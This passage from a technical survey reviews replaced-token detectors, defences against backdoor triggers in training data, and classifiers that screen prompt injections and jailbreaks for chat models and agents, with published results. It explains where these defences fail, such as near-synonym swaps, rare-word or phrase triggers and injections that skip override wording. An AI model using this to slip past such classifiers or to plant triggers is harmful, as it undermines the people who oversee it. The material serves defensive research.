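SCRIPT scored slightly higher than ELECTRA on GLUE, averaging 81.3 against 80.4 for the small models and 85.8 against 85.1 for the larger ones. Both methods trained on the same text for the same number of steps, but in the small-model test SCRIPT completed 22.7 steps a second, compared with 31.3 for ELECTRA. Nijkamp and colleagues accept that the two may be about equally efficient for a given amount of training time.

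The SCRIPT paper also tested the detection probabilities directly, which is unusual in this literature. A speech recogniser produced up to 100 candidate transcripts for each recording, and SCRIPT helped choose among them by summing log(1 − q_t) over the tokens, where q_t is the predicted probability that token t was replaced. Transcripts with many suspicious words therefore scored badly. On clear test recordings, the word error rate fell from 7.26% to 6.12%. A small BERT model achieved 5.80%, but it had to process each transcript once per token instead of just once. The result suggests that the probabilities carry over to errors that did not come from the model's own guesses, though speech recognition errors are not designed to escape notice.

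### GanLM: marking and repairing

*GANLM* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) applies the task of marking replaced tokens to a model that generates text. It starts with an encoder-decoder model, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output from left to right, and adds a second, smaller decoder as the discriminator.

During pretraining, the encoder reads a sentence with some stretches masked, and the first decoder predicts the missing words. The discriminator reads a sample of these predictions in both directions and labels each token as right or wrong. Its mistakes then supply the material for a repair task. If it accepted a wrong word, that word goes into the text that the first decoder will see. If it flagged a correct word, the program samples a wrong one to put there instead. In Yang and colleagues' example, "gardener watered" becomes "guardian watering", and the decoder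 has to produce "gardener watered" while reading the faulty version as its preceding text. About 7.5% of the tokens end up altered in this way. The total loss is:

L = L_LM + 10·L_detect + L_repair

On one-sentence summaries of news articles, scored by word overlap with a reference, the model reached 44.44 without the discriminator and 44.28 with detection training, so detection alone did not help on this task. Adding the repair task raised the score to 44.74, and keeping the discriminator during fine-tuning as well raised it to 45.36. Detection alone looked more useful in translation, where the detection-only version averaged 32.1 BLEU and mT5, a rival encoder-decoder model, averaged 31.7, but those models also differed in other parts of their pretraining.

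Yang and colleagues drop GanLM's discriminator when the model is used. Before then, the discriminator checks the model's own guesses about the output and never marks alterations in the input. GanLM is evidence that detection and text generation can share an encoder, but it does not show whether the finished model could identify a manipulated word in its input.

### Attaching a discriminator to a left-to-right model

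Most current chat models are next-token models, so when they process a word they cannot use the words after it. In "The pilot opened the plane", the internal state at "opened" reflects only "The pilot opened", which is good English. The word becomes suspicious at "plane", two tokens later. A discriminator that judges each token on arrival can flag words that fit badly with the preceding text, but it will miss a replacement that only later words expose.

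The discriminators in ELECTRA, SCRIPT and GanLM avoid the problem because they read in both directions. R2D2's token-level discriminator reads from left to right, but it has source data to check the text against, and an ordinary prompt includes nothing comparable.

One option is to delay the judgement. The discriminator predicts the label of token t from the state at token t + d, where d is the delay:

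q_t = sigmoid(w · h_(t+d))

With d = 2, the discriminator would classify "opened" from the state at "plane". The delay matters little when the text is a prompt, because the model reads all of it before answering. It matters more when the model checks its own writing, because it flags a token only after writing more words. The last d tokens of a text also need padding or a judgement based on less context. A long delay gives the discriminator more evidence, but the state at t + d then has to retain information about token t while predicting the next token. The ELECTRA, SCRIPT and GanLM results do not show which value of d is best or how much accuracy a delay would recover.

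Another option is a head, a small output layer, that gives one label for the whole text. It can read the state after the final token, when the model has processed the whole text, but it cannot locate the alteration. Clark and colleagues tried a related idea in ELECTRA. They left 20% of the inputs unaltered and added a head that predicted whether an input had been altered. Scores on later tasks fell slightly. The trial used a bidirectional encoder and measured the effect on those tasks, so it is weak evidence of how accurate such a label would be in a chat model.

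A separate bidirectional encoder has the most evidence behind it, since ELECTRA is one. It can mark a complete prompt before the chat model reads it, and it can be very small by current standards, but it is an additional model to run and maintain. If it splits the text into different tokens than the chat model does, a program has to align its marks with the chat model's tokens. Training the separate encoder also doesn't change the chat model's weights. In GanLM, the detection loss does train the generative model through a shared encoder, but that requires an encoder-decoder design from the start.

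A developer could also turn a copy of the left-to-right model into the detector. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that adapted the 270-million-parameter Gemma-3 by removing the restriction to earlier tokens, adding a mask symbol and training the model to recover 30% of the tokens. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that left-to-right training followed by masked-token training produced better encoders than masked-token training alone. A generative model therefore looks like a good starting point for a bidirectional detector, although both studies used masked-token training rather than replacement detection.

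### Useful representations are not the same as attack detection

GLUE scores measure how well an encoder learns a new task after pretraining, not how many altered words it would find or how many unaltered ones it would flag. A model could improve on GLUE while becoming a worse detector, especially since fine-tuning replaces the output layer that marked replaced tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tested a small ELECTRA model with synonyms and distracting sentences, and found that good pretraining did not make the fine-tuned model hard to fool.

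The source of the replacements limits what the discriminator can learn. Clark and colleagues derive the output of an ideal discriminator for one token in a given context. Let p be the token's probability in ordinary text, g the probability that the generator gives it, and r the number of unmasked tokens for each masked one, about 5.7 when the program masks 15%. Rewritten as a probability of replacement, their result is:

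q = g(1 − p) / (r·p + g)

A word with p = 0.01 and g = 0.10 gets q = 0.63, because the generator proposes it ten times as often as people write it. A much rarer word, which people write in that place once in 100,000 times and the generator proposes once in a million, gets a q of only 0.017. The ideal discriminator treats it as original, because an odd word that the generator hardly ever chooses most probably came from the real text. An attacker who picks words differently from the generator could benefit from this. The same reasoning applies to misspellings, which appear in real text but which a generator trained on mostly correct writing will seldom produce.

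Real discriminators are not ideal, which may help them detect manipulated text. A network that has learned which words generally fit their context may flag a strange word that an ideal discriminator would not. That would help explain why RTD-Guard can reuse such a discriminator against attackers, and why other researchers have tried ELECTRA on backdoor triggers, which are words planted in training data that later switch a model's behaviour.

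## Detecting deliberate changes and acting on the flag

Once a discriminator has flagged a text, the system can repair it, refuse it, ask the user about it or send it to a reviewer. If the text is training data, the developer can delete it. The responses that do more harm when the flag is wrong need much more certainty.

### The cost of a wrong flag

| Action | Effect of a wrong flag | What makes it worse |
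|---|---|---|
| Repair the flagged words | A correct word changes, sometimes along with the meaning | Too little context to choose a replacement |
| Refuse the text | The user gets no answer to a legitimate request | No way to appeal |
| Ask the user | An interruption, or a stalled task if the user is away | Frequent questions, which people start to approve unread |
| Send to review | A delay and some of the reviewer's time | High traffic |
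| Drop from an agent's working context | The agent lacks information it needs | Long tasks with many inputs |
| Drop from the training set | One example fewer | Wrong flags that fall mostly on one class or style of writing |

Let p be the probability that a text is altered, C_w the cost of acting on a clean text, and C_m the cost of letting an altered one through. If the action fully prevents the harm, it is worth taking when:

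p > C_w / (C_w + C_m)

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the system should refuse any text with p above 1%. If a needless question to the user is a tenth as bad as a needless refusal, asking is worthwhile when p is above about 0.1%. One detector can therefore be used with several cut-offs, if its probabilities are accurate for the rate of attacks in actual use.

Microsoft Azure's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the model card of an early classifier that detects attacks on chat models, recommends blocking flagged inputs when the risk is high and some false positives are tolerable. The card also describes using the classifier to decide which inputs people should investigate first. The reviewers' labels, including those that correct wrong flags, can then serve as training data.

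### DISP: finding a word and replacing it

DISP, which Zhou, Jiang and colleagues proposed in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, repairs a text before a classifier reads it. The classifier itself does not change. DISP works in three steps:

1. The discriminator, a BERT model with a small output layer, produces a vector T_i for each token and calculates a score w_c · T_i + b_c for each label c, "altered" or "original". DISP flags the token if "altered" has the higher score.
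2. The embedding estimator, a second BERT model, reads the two tokens on each side of a flagged position, with a mask symbol in place of the flagged token. From its own vector for that position, it calculates e_i = T_i·W, a list of 300 numbers that represents the meaning of the missing word.
3. A nearest-neighbour search finds the word whose stored vector is closest to e_i and puts it in the text. The search follows links between similar words instead of checking the whole vocabulary, so its running time grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

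The discriminator trains on a new random sample of character and word alterations on each pass through the data. The estimator minimises the squared distance between its output e_i and the original word's vector, so it learns to approximate the original meaning without having to recover the exact word. In one example, DISP replaced the misspelling "orignal" with "imaginative" and the classifier still rated the film review correctly, but the same repair would be unacceptable in a contract or a quotation.

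Zhou and colleagues tested DISP on sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and on whole film reviews averaging 262 words (IMDb). The attacks inserted, deleted or swapped characters, or replaced a word with a random word or one of the ten words with the most similar vectors. The researchers generated 50 altered versions of each test text and kept one that changed the classifier's prediction. If none did, they kept the version that left the classifier least confident.

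In the results below, precision is the share of flagged tokens that were altered, and recall is the share of altered tokens that the detector flagged. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

| Data | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Spelling corrector | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| SST-2 | DISP | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| IMDb | Spelling corrector | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
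| IMDb | DISP | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

On IMDb, the spelling corrector changed about 36 unaltered words for every altered one. DISP was far more precise but missed most alterations. It was weakest on words replaced by others with similar vectors, where its F1 was 0.51 on SST-2 and 0.20 on IMDb, compared with 0.93 and 0.65 for inserted characters. A near-synonym often fits the sentence, so it gives the discriminator little evidence of a change.

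The next table compares the classifier's accuracy, in percent, under different defences. Two of the defences retrain the classifier on altered text, while the spelling corrector and DISP change only its input.

| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | IMDb, clean | IMDb, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 63.5 | 94.3 | 85.7 |
| Spelling corrector | 91.7 | 78.2 | 91.9 | 87.8 |
| Training on a fixed set of altered texts | 91.7 | 78.9 | 93.9 | 87.5 |
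| Training on new altered texts in each pass | 91.9 | 77.9 | 90.0 | 88.6 |
| DISP | 92.3 | 80.8 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| DISP and spelling corrector | 92.0 | 85.0 | 94.0 | 90.9 |

DISP's wrong flags did not measurably lower accuracy on clean SST-2 sentences, but lowered it by half a point on clean IMDb text. Under attack, DISP beat training on altered text by about two points on SST-2 and more than four on IMDb. Adding the spelling corrector helped on SST-2 but hurt on IMDb, where it changed too many correct words.

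Zhou and colleagues separated detection failures from repair failures by replacing the words that DISP flagged in SST-2 with the originals. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 84.3%. Perfect repairs would therefore recover only 3.5 of the 11.5 points still lost to the attacks, and most of the remaining loss comes from alterations that the discriminator missed.

The IMDb results are harder to explain, because DISP found only 21% of the replacements with similar vectors, yet accuracy on those reviews was 93.5%. DISP can only repair words it has flagged, so good repairs alone cannot account for this accuracy. DISP's needless replacements may also have disrupted attacks that depended on the exact wording of the rest of the review.

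Some repairs changed the prediction for the worse. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", the surrounding words give little indication of the missing one. DISP replaced the misspelled word with "that", and the classifier then labeled the negative review positive. In a sentence with three misspellings, DISP changed "funtny" to "silly" and "gbad" to "one", which changed the rating from positive to negative. Repairing several words at once is difficult because each altered word is also part of the context for the others.

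A version of DISP trained on IMDb achieved 80.1% accuracy on attacked SST-2 sentences, almost the same as the version trained on SST-2. DISP can therefore work without the classifier's own training data, but both datasets consist of film reviews, so the result is weak evidence about unrelated kinds of text. When the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, attacks lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 12.1%, and DISP raised it to 55.0%. An altered sentence may really be ungrammatical, so repairing it is appropriate only if the task is to judge what the writer originally wrote.

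The attacks did not adapt to DISP. They searched for alterations that fooled the classifier but did not require those alterations to evade the discriminator too. DISP's low recall on near-synonyms suggests that a search with that requirement would still find many usable alterations.

### BFClass: removing poisoned training texts

In a backdoor attack, the attacker inserts a chosen word, called the trigger, into some of the training texts and changes their labels to a target class. A classifier trained on this data works normally on ordinary text but predicts the target class when the text contains the trigger. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala et al., 2021) uses ELECTRA, which is pretrained to identify replaced tokens, to find the altered texts and delete them before training a new classifier.

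They first looked for the triggers that would be hardest to find, which were moderately common words at random positions. When they inserted "director" at a fixed position in 0.5% of the training reviews, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time, but a simple count of word positions exposes this trigger. At random positions, the same amount of poisoning succeeded only 22.9% of the time, and an attacker had to poison about 1% of the reviews to exceed 90%. Rare words need less poisoning but stand out because nearly every text that contains them has the same label.

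A common word needs more poisoned texts because the classifier also meets it in many clean ones. For a BERT classifier, the smallest share of the training set that an attacker had to poison for a 90% success rate was roughly:

m(w) = 0.092·ρ(w) + 0.15

Both m(w) and ρ(w), the share of texts that contain the word w, are percentages. BFClass uses this relationship to rule out innocent words:

1. ELECTRA's discriminator scores every token in every training text. The highest-scoring token in each text becomes a candidate trigger.
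2. For each candidate, the program counts how often it was the highest-scoring token in texts with each label. It keeps the word if the largest count exceeds m(w) percent of the training set.
3. The program deletes every text in which one of the remaining words scored highest. If another text contains the word, the program runs the poisoned classifier on it with and without the word, and deletes the text if the prediction changes.

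In one IMDb training set of 42,500 reviews, the trigger "wrong" had a count of 334, above its threshold of 176. The word "the" had a higher count, 713, but a threshold of 3,679, so the program discarded it. The second step does not need a list of harmless words, since an attacker who used "the" as a trigger would have to poison thousands of reviews.

Li, Mekala and colleagues tested BFClass on IMDb, SST-2 and Yelp restaurant reviews. They used five triggers at a time and poisoned 1% of the training texts with each. BFClass found every trigger, with no false positives, and deleted 95% to 97% of the poisoned texts. The attack success rate fell from 94.9% to 16.2% on IMDb, from 92.2% to 10.6% on SST-2, and from 91.0% to 13.0% on Yelp. Classifiers trained only on the unpoisoned texts had rates of 17.0%, 9.2% and 15.4%, so the remaining successes are mostly ordinary classification errors.

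Without the second step, BFClass still removed 97% of the poisoned texts on Yelp, but fewer than 8% of the texts it deleted were poisoned. With 400 poisoned texts in a training set of 8,000, that means about 5,000 deletions. The new classifier's F1 on clean text, averaged over the rating classes, was 38.1, compared with 50.1 for the full BFClass. On IMDb, deleting nearly half of a much larger training set lowered accuracy only from 85.1% to 83.3%. A few wrong deletions do little harm when the remaining texts contain the same information, but many can damage a small or unbalanced training set.

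The test attacks suited BFClass because they matched its assumptions that the attacker uses single-word triggers and wants a success rate of at least 90%. A trigger that is a phrase or sentence may contain no single token that looks out of place. BFClass also needs a new estimate of m(w) for each type of classifier, which requires simulating attacks on that type.

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) retested BFClass with other attacks and obtained much weaker results. BFClass lowered attack success by 87 points for rare trigger words on SST-2, but by an average of only 23 points across four datasets. Against the inserted sentence "I watched this 3D movie", it was ineffective on all four. In three of the datasets, the word attacks put several triggers in each poisoned text, so removing one might leave the prediction unchanged.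 The retest may understate BFClass's effectiveness, because Li, Wu and colleagues describe it as deleting a text only if the prediction changes, while the original procedure also deletes every text in which a trigger was the most suspicious token.

### ELECTRA as a first filter

Li, Wu and colleagues use ELECTRA differently in AttDef, their own defence. If ELECTRA labels any token as replaced, AttDef traces the poisoned classifier's prediction back through the network to estimate how much each token in the text contributed to it. AttDef then masks the tokens that contributed most and runs the classifier again. It sets the cut-off for masking so that accuracy on a clean validation set falls by no more than 2%.

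When AttDef could also search the poisoned training set for triggers, it reduced attack success by an average of 80 points and clean accuracy by 2.9 points. Without the training set, the reductions were 48 and 1.7 points. ONION, an earlier defence that deletes words if the text becomes more predictable without them, had similar average reductions of 44 and 1.6 points, but the two defences performed very differently on individual datasets. On IMDb, AttDef reduced attack success by 51 points. ONION reduced it by only 0.1, because deleting one word hardly changes how predictable a long review is. On a collection of tweets, AttDef reduced attack success by 24 points and ONION by 64.

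ELECTRA wrongly flagged 24% of clean SST-2 sentences, 42% of news texts, 74% of tweets and 93% of IMDb reviews. Much of this variation follows from the rule that a single token is enough to flag a text. If ELECTRA mislabels each word with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of flagging a clean text of n words is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

An error rate of 1.4% per word would account for the 24% on SST-2, where sentences average 19 words. At the same rate, ELECTRA would flag 96% of IMDb reviews, which average 228 words in this dataset. Length does not explain the result on tweets, which average only 25 words. ELECTRA probably flagged their informal language because it was pretrained mostly on edited text.

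These rates would be too high if every flag led to a refusal. In AttDef, a wrong flag only sends the text to the second test, so even a poor filter can help. Adding ELECTRA to the version of AttDef without access to the training set cut the average loss of clean accuracy across the four datasets from 3.2 to 1.7 points. Most of the improvement came from SST-2, where ELECTRA let three quarters of the clean sentences through.

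BFClass and AttDef protect text classifiers, and their searches of the training set use each text's class label. Generative models usually train on passages without such labels, so a search for words that appear suspiciously often with one label would need a substitute, such as grouping training examples by the kind of response they contain.

### Input classifiers for chat models and agents

Developers now place classifiers in front of chat models and agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. These classifiers usually classify a text by its purpose instead of marking changed tokens. Their targets include prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to override a model's safety training.

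Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of such classifiers from Meta. According to the model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta built them from small DeBERTaV3 encoders, which are pretrained with replaced token detection. Meta then trained them to label a whole text as benign or malicious. They read up to 512 tokens at a time, so a program has to split longer texts into segments.

The first Prompt Guard was also meant to catch instructions that might divert a model without openly overriding anything. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) reports that this produced too many false positives, because the classifier had no information about what the user or the application was trying to do. An instruction to send an email may be an attack in a product review but normal in a message from the user. Prompt Guard 2 is therefore meant to detect only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions.

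It does use an energy-based loss. If s_c is the classifier's raw score for class c, the usual definition of energy is:

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(s_c)

The energy becomes strongly negative when at least one score is very high. Besides the ordinary classification loss, Meta penalises large negative energies on benign training prompts. This discourages overconfidence about the benign examples the classifier has seen, which should help it with unfamiliar text. Meta also modified the tokeniser to resist extra spaces and words broken into fragments.

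With the cut-off set to flag 1% of benign prompts, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in Meta's private test set, compared with 21.2% for the first version. Meta credits the new loss for the improvement, but the training data, scope and tokeniser also changed, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the loss.

Chennabasappa and colleagues also tested the larger model on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions. Attack success fell from 17.6% to 7.5%, while task completion fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. A second defence, in which a large language model checks whether the agent's actions still serve the user's goal, reduced attack success to 2.9% but also reduced task completion to 43.1%. The runs contained only one type of attack, so the results are weak evidence about other types.

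Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false positives independently. He ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each benchmark task without a language model or an attacker, so every output was harmless by construction. The larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of 339 AgentDojo outputs and none of 1,533 from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The smaller one flagged none in either. Of three other detectors, Horizon-Labs did about as well, while PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 did much worse:

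| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |

PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but a low false positive rate on normal prose does not show that a detector will handle the terse, structured text that tools return.

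Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's outputs, whether the system then drops the output or asks a person. This probably overstates how much asking disrupts a task, because a user who is present can approve a harmless output and continue. Still, the chance of an interruption grows with each output. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of outputs would interrupt about 18% of tasks with 20 outputs, if its errors were independent.

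Prompt Guard 2 misses many attacks despite its low false positive rates. At a 1% false positive rate, the larger model detected 69% of the injections in AgentDojo, 58% in τ-bench and 10% in BIPIA, a benchmark of injected emails, tables and code. Its narrow scope probably accounts for some of the gap from Meta's 97.5%, since an injected instruction need not mention earlier instructions. Horizon-Labs, which trained on text resembling agents' inputs, detected 82%, 100% and 38% on the same benchmarks.

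*LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, reports far more false alarms from Prompt Guard 2. The classifier wrongly flagged 75% of harmless inputs when the task was reviewing papers, 41% when it was screening job applications and 95% when it was summarising emails. Long documents contain more segments that could raise an alarm, but length alone cannot explain these rates. In Liu's tests, the larger model flagged 0.1% of ordinary text passages. At that rate, a document of 100 independent passages would have only about a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. The type of document or the way the benchmark runs the classifier must also matter, so developers need to measure false positives on their own inputs.

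Many false positives come from words that also appear in attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested classifiers on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain such words. Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.8% with one suspicious word to 10.6% with three, and Llama Guard 4's rose from 0% to 2.7%. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) similarly found that defences reacted to certain words, to the topic and to the position of an instruction in the prompt, even when the request was harmless. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) cites a warning from NotInject's creators that prompts built around chosen words may underestimate false alarms on realistic text.

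Anthropic's classifiers look for requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including any that users have disguised. In the first version, a wrong flag led to a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. On a million conversations, that would be about 3,800 extra refusals.

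In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a small classifier checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. In one version, about 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier. As with AttDef's use of ELECTRA, a wrong flag at the first stage adds some computation but does not affect the user unless the second stage repeats the mistake. Both classifiers also read the model's answer as it appears, because a disguised request may look harmless until the model starts to respond.

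In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the language model's internal states, so it reuses calculations that the model has already made. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over the latest M tokens. If z_t is the score at token t, the average is:

z̄_t = (1/M) Σ_(k=0 to M−1) z_(t−k)

One stray high score then has little effect, whereas a single mislabelled token is enough for AttDef's first filter to flag a text. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the complete system on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of conversations. This figure includes any correct flags, so the share of users wrongly refused would be no higher. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, no attack obtained answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

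## Character-level consistency losses

A character-level consistency loss penalises a model for responding differently to a text x and a copy x′ in which a program has changed some characters. Computing the loss does not require a labelled answer, so the model can also train on unlabelled text.

### Comparing predictions

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y after reading x. A common choice for the loss is the KL divergence between the two predictions:

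KL(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′)) = Σ_y p(y|x) log [ p(y|x) / p(y|x′) ]

Suppose a classifier gives a clean film review a 0.9 probability of being positive and a 0.1 probability of being negative. After a misspelling, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is:

0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

This divergence is about 0.23 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The classifier rates the review positive both times, so its accuracy is unchanged. The loss still penalises the drop in confidence, which matters because a second misspelling might change the rating.

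The KL divergence depends on the order of the two predictions, and reversing them here gives 0.31. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in both orders. It compares each prediction with their midpoint, here (0.75, 0.25), and averages the two results:

JS = ½ (0.072 + 0.054) = 0.063

JS divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, so a few badly misread texts cannot dominate training. When two predictions are close, it is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so it needs about four times the weight to have the same effect.

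### Holding the clean prediction fixed

The loss falls if the prediction for the altered text moves towards the prediction for the clean text, but also if the clean prediction gets worse. In the example, the gradient on each of the classifier's raw scores, which it converts into probabilities, is 0.30 for the altered review and 0.16 for the clean one. About a third of the initial gradient therefore makes the classifier less sure of a correct answer.

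A stop-gradient removes this incentive by treating the clean prediction as a constant when calculating the gradient. The loss then only pulls the altered prediction, using the model's own prediction on clean text as the training target. Both predictions come from the same weights, so the clean one can still drift as those weights are updated.

A loss that uses the prediction on the clean text as its target also trains the classifier to repeat any mistake in that prediction. If the classifier gives a negative review a 0.9 probability of being positive, the loss trains it to give the misspelled copy a similar probability. Symmetric losses usually let both predictions change, so the prediction on the altered copy can improve the one on the clean text or make it worse.

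### Balancing the consistency loss against the task loss

A classifier that gives every review a 0.5 probability of being positive has a consistency loss of zero, but it has a high task loss, the ordinary penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. For a positive review, the task loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693, compared with −log 0.9 = 0.105 for the classifier in the example.

Let b be the weight of the consistency loss. The example classifier has a total loss of 0.105 + 0.226b, and the uninformative one has a total of 0.693 for any b. The uninformative classifier has the lower total if b is above about 2.6. A classifier that gave 0.9 to both versions would have a total of 0.105, lower than either. Training should favour that solution, but it may be hard to learn when the misspellings are severe. A large b then makes uninformative predictions an easy way to reduce the loss.

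### Matching texts with different numbers of tokens

Aligning the original text with its misspelled version is a problem when the loss compares predictions or internal states token by token, because the two may have different numbers of tokens. For example, "museum" may be one token and "musuem" three. A classifier that gives one answer per text doesn't need this alignment.

One solution is to compare words, since most character edits leave the number of words unchanged. This requires one state for each word. Ma and colleagues used the state of each word's first token when they measured how much misspellings change a model's internal states. In a model that processes text from left to right, the last token would be a better choice, because only its state can reflect the whole word. Comparing words fails if an edit adds or removes a space.

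Another solution is to average the states over the whole sentence, which gives one vector regardless of length. Averaging discards word order and can hide a large change in a single word.

A generative model can avoid the problem by comparing its responses instead. The program supplies the same response y, with T tokens, after the clean and the altered prompt, and compares the next-token predictions at each position:

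L_consistency = (1/T) Σ_t KL(p(·|x, y_1…y_(t−1)) ‖ p(·|x′, y_1…y_(t−1)))

The positions match even if the prompts have different lengths. Some positions contribute little, because the response so far already makes the next token obvious. After "The museum opens at", the next token depends heavily on the prompt, but the full stop at the end of the sentence hardly does.

### Consistency or correct labels

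If the training text has correct answers, a developer could simply train on misspelled copies with the same answers. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, compared the two approaches on finding names of people, places and organisations in English and German text. For a clean sentence x and its misspelled copy x′, the losses were:

L_augmentation = L_task(x) + α·L_task(x′)

L_stability = L_task(x) + α·Σ_i KL(p_i(·|x) ‖ p_i(·|x′))

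Here p_i is the prediction for word i. Augmentation gives the model the correct labels for the misspelled sentence, while the stability loss gives it only its own predictions for the clean sentence. As written, the stability loss has no stop-gradient. The training misspellings were random insertions, deletions and substitutions at a rate of 10%. The tests used errors typical of scanned text and two collections of human misspellings.

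Both methods helped considerably. With BERT's representations and English text, augmentation raised the F1 score on text with scanning errors from 68.2 to 79.3, and the stability loss raised it to 78.2. On one set of human misspellings, augmentation raised the score from 65.7 to 75.4, and the stability loss raised it to 73.5. The scores on clean text stayed within 0.1 points of the original 90.9.

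Namysl and colleagues compared augmentation with the stability loss on eight combinations of dataset and text representation, each with three kinds of noisy text. Augmentation scored higher in 20 of the 24 comparisons, and by about one point on average across all 24. This is probably because correct labels are better targets than predictions that may be wrong. The stability loss still gave most of the benefit without labels for the noisy copies, so it might be useful on unlabelled text, though the experiments did not test this.

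The exact pattern of errors in training mattered little. Models trained on errors that matched the real frequencies of scanning errors did at most slightly better on scanning errors than models trained on random errors. The best values of α were between 0.5 and 2.0, and a value of 5.0 lowered scores on clean text. Vague predictions could explain that drop, but the experiment also included augmentation, which does not reward vague predictions.

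Namysl and colleagues kept the pretrained representations fixed and trained only the labeling layers, so their results do not show what effect the loss would have if it also changed the underlying language model.

### A triplet loss in three languages

Udomcharoenchaikit, Boonkwan and Vateekul (2022), in *Towards improving the robustness of sequential labeling models against typographical adversarial examples*, applied consistency losses to internal states. They averaged the states over each sentence and scaled the result to length one. Writing z_c for the clean sentence's vector and z_p for that of its misspelled copy, the simpler loss is their squared distance:

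L_pair = ‖z_c − z_p‖²

Giving every sentence the same vector would reduce this loss to zero. The triplet loss discourages that by adding a random sentence from the training set, with vector z_r:

L_triplet = max(0, ‖z_c − z_p‖² − ‖z_c − z_r‖² + 0.2)

The loss is zero only if the clean sentence is closer to its misspelled copy than to the random sentence by at least 0.2 in squared distance. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, where cos is the cosine similarity, so this margin is a difference of 0.1 in cosine similarity.

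The study covered finding names, dividing sentences into phrases (chunking) and labelling parts of speech in English, as well as labelling parts of speech in Thai and German. The training misspellings were swaps, deletions, substitutions and capitalisation errors. The tests used only insertions, which the models had not seen in training. In the hardest test, an attacker with access to the model altered words of at least four letters, choosing the insertions that most harmed its predictions.

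All the robust models trained on labelled misspellings, and some added one of the two consistency losses. Their F1 scores in the hardest test were:

| Task | Clean training | Labelled misspellings | With pair loss | With triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English names | 39.0 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| English phrases | 66.0 | 78.9 | 80.1 | 80.6 |
| English parts of speech | 78.0 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
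| Thai parts of speech | 75.1 | 86.7 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| German parts of speech | 71.6 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 88.2 |

Labelled misspellings accounted for nearly all the improvement. The triplet loss helped only with phrases, where its lead of 1.6 points was not much larger than the variation between the three training runs. None of the methods lowered the clean score by more than 0.3 points.

Sentence similarities help explain why the pair loss did poorly. On the English names task, compared with labelled misspellings alone, it raised the average cosine similarity between clean sentences and their misspelled copies from 0.75 to 0.85, but it also raised the similarity between clean and random sentences from 0.54 to 0.81. The sentence vectors had partly collapsed even though the task loss was still in use. The model labels each word from that word's own state, so the sentence averages can converge without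 ruining the labels.

The triplet loss prevented the collapse by pushing random sentences away, lowering their similarity to 0.29. It did not bring misspelled copies closer, as their similarity fell slightly to 0.71. Without the triplet loss, the average difference between the two similarities already exceeded 0.1 in all five tests, so many sentences probably met the margin and needed no correction. The difference was smallest for phrases, at 0.11. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues also explain the gain on that task by noting that a phrase can cover much of a sentence, which makes a loss on the whole sentence more relevant to it.

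Results on real misspellings were less encouraging. On 41 Thai tweets, the baseline scored 68.8, labelled misspellings 69.3 and the triplet loss 69.1, and the differences were not statistically significant. On German sentences with real errors, every method scored about 98.2. Only 4% of the German words were misspelled, so there was little room for improvement. The tweet scores had much more room to improve, but the sample was very small and the tweets differed in vocabulary and style from the technical papers used for training.

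### Self-teaching for search

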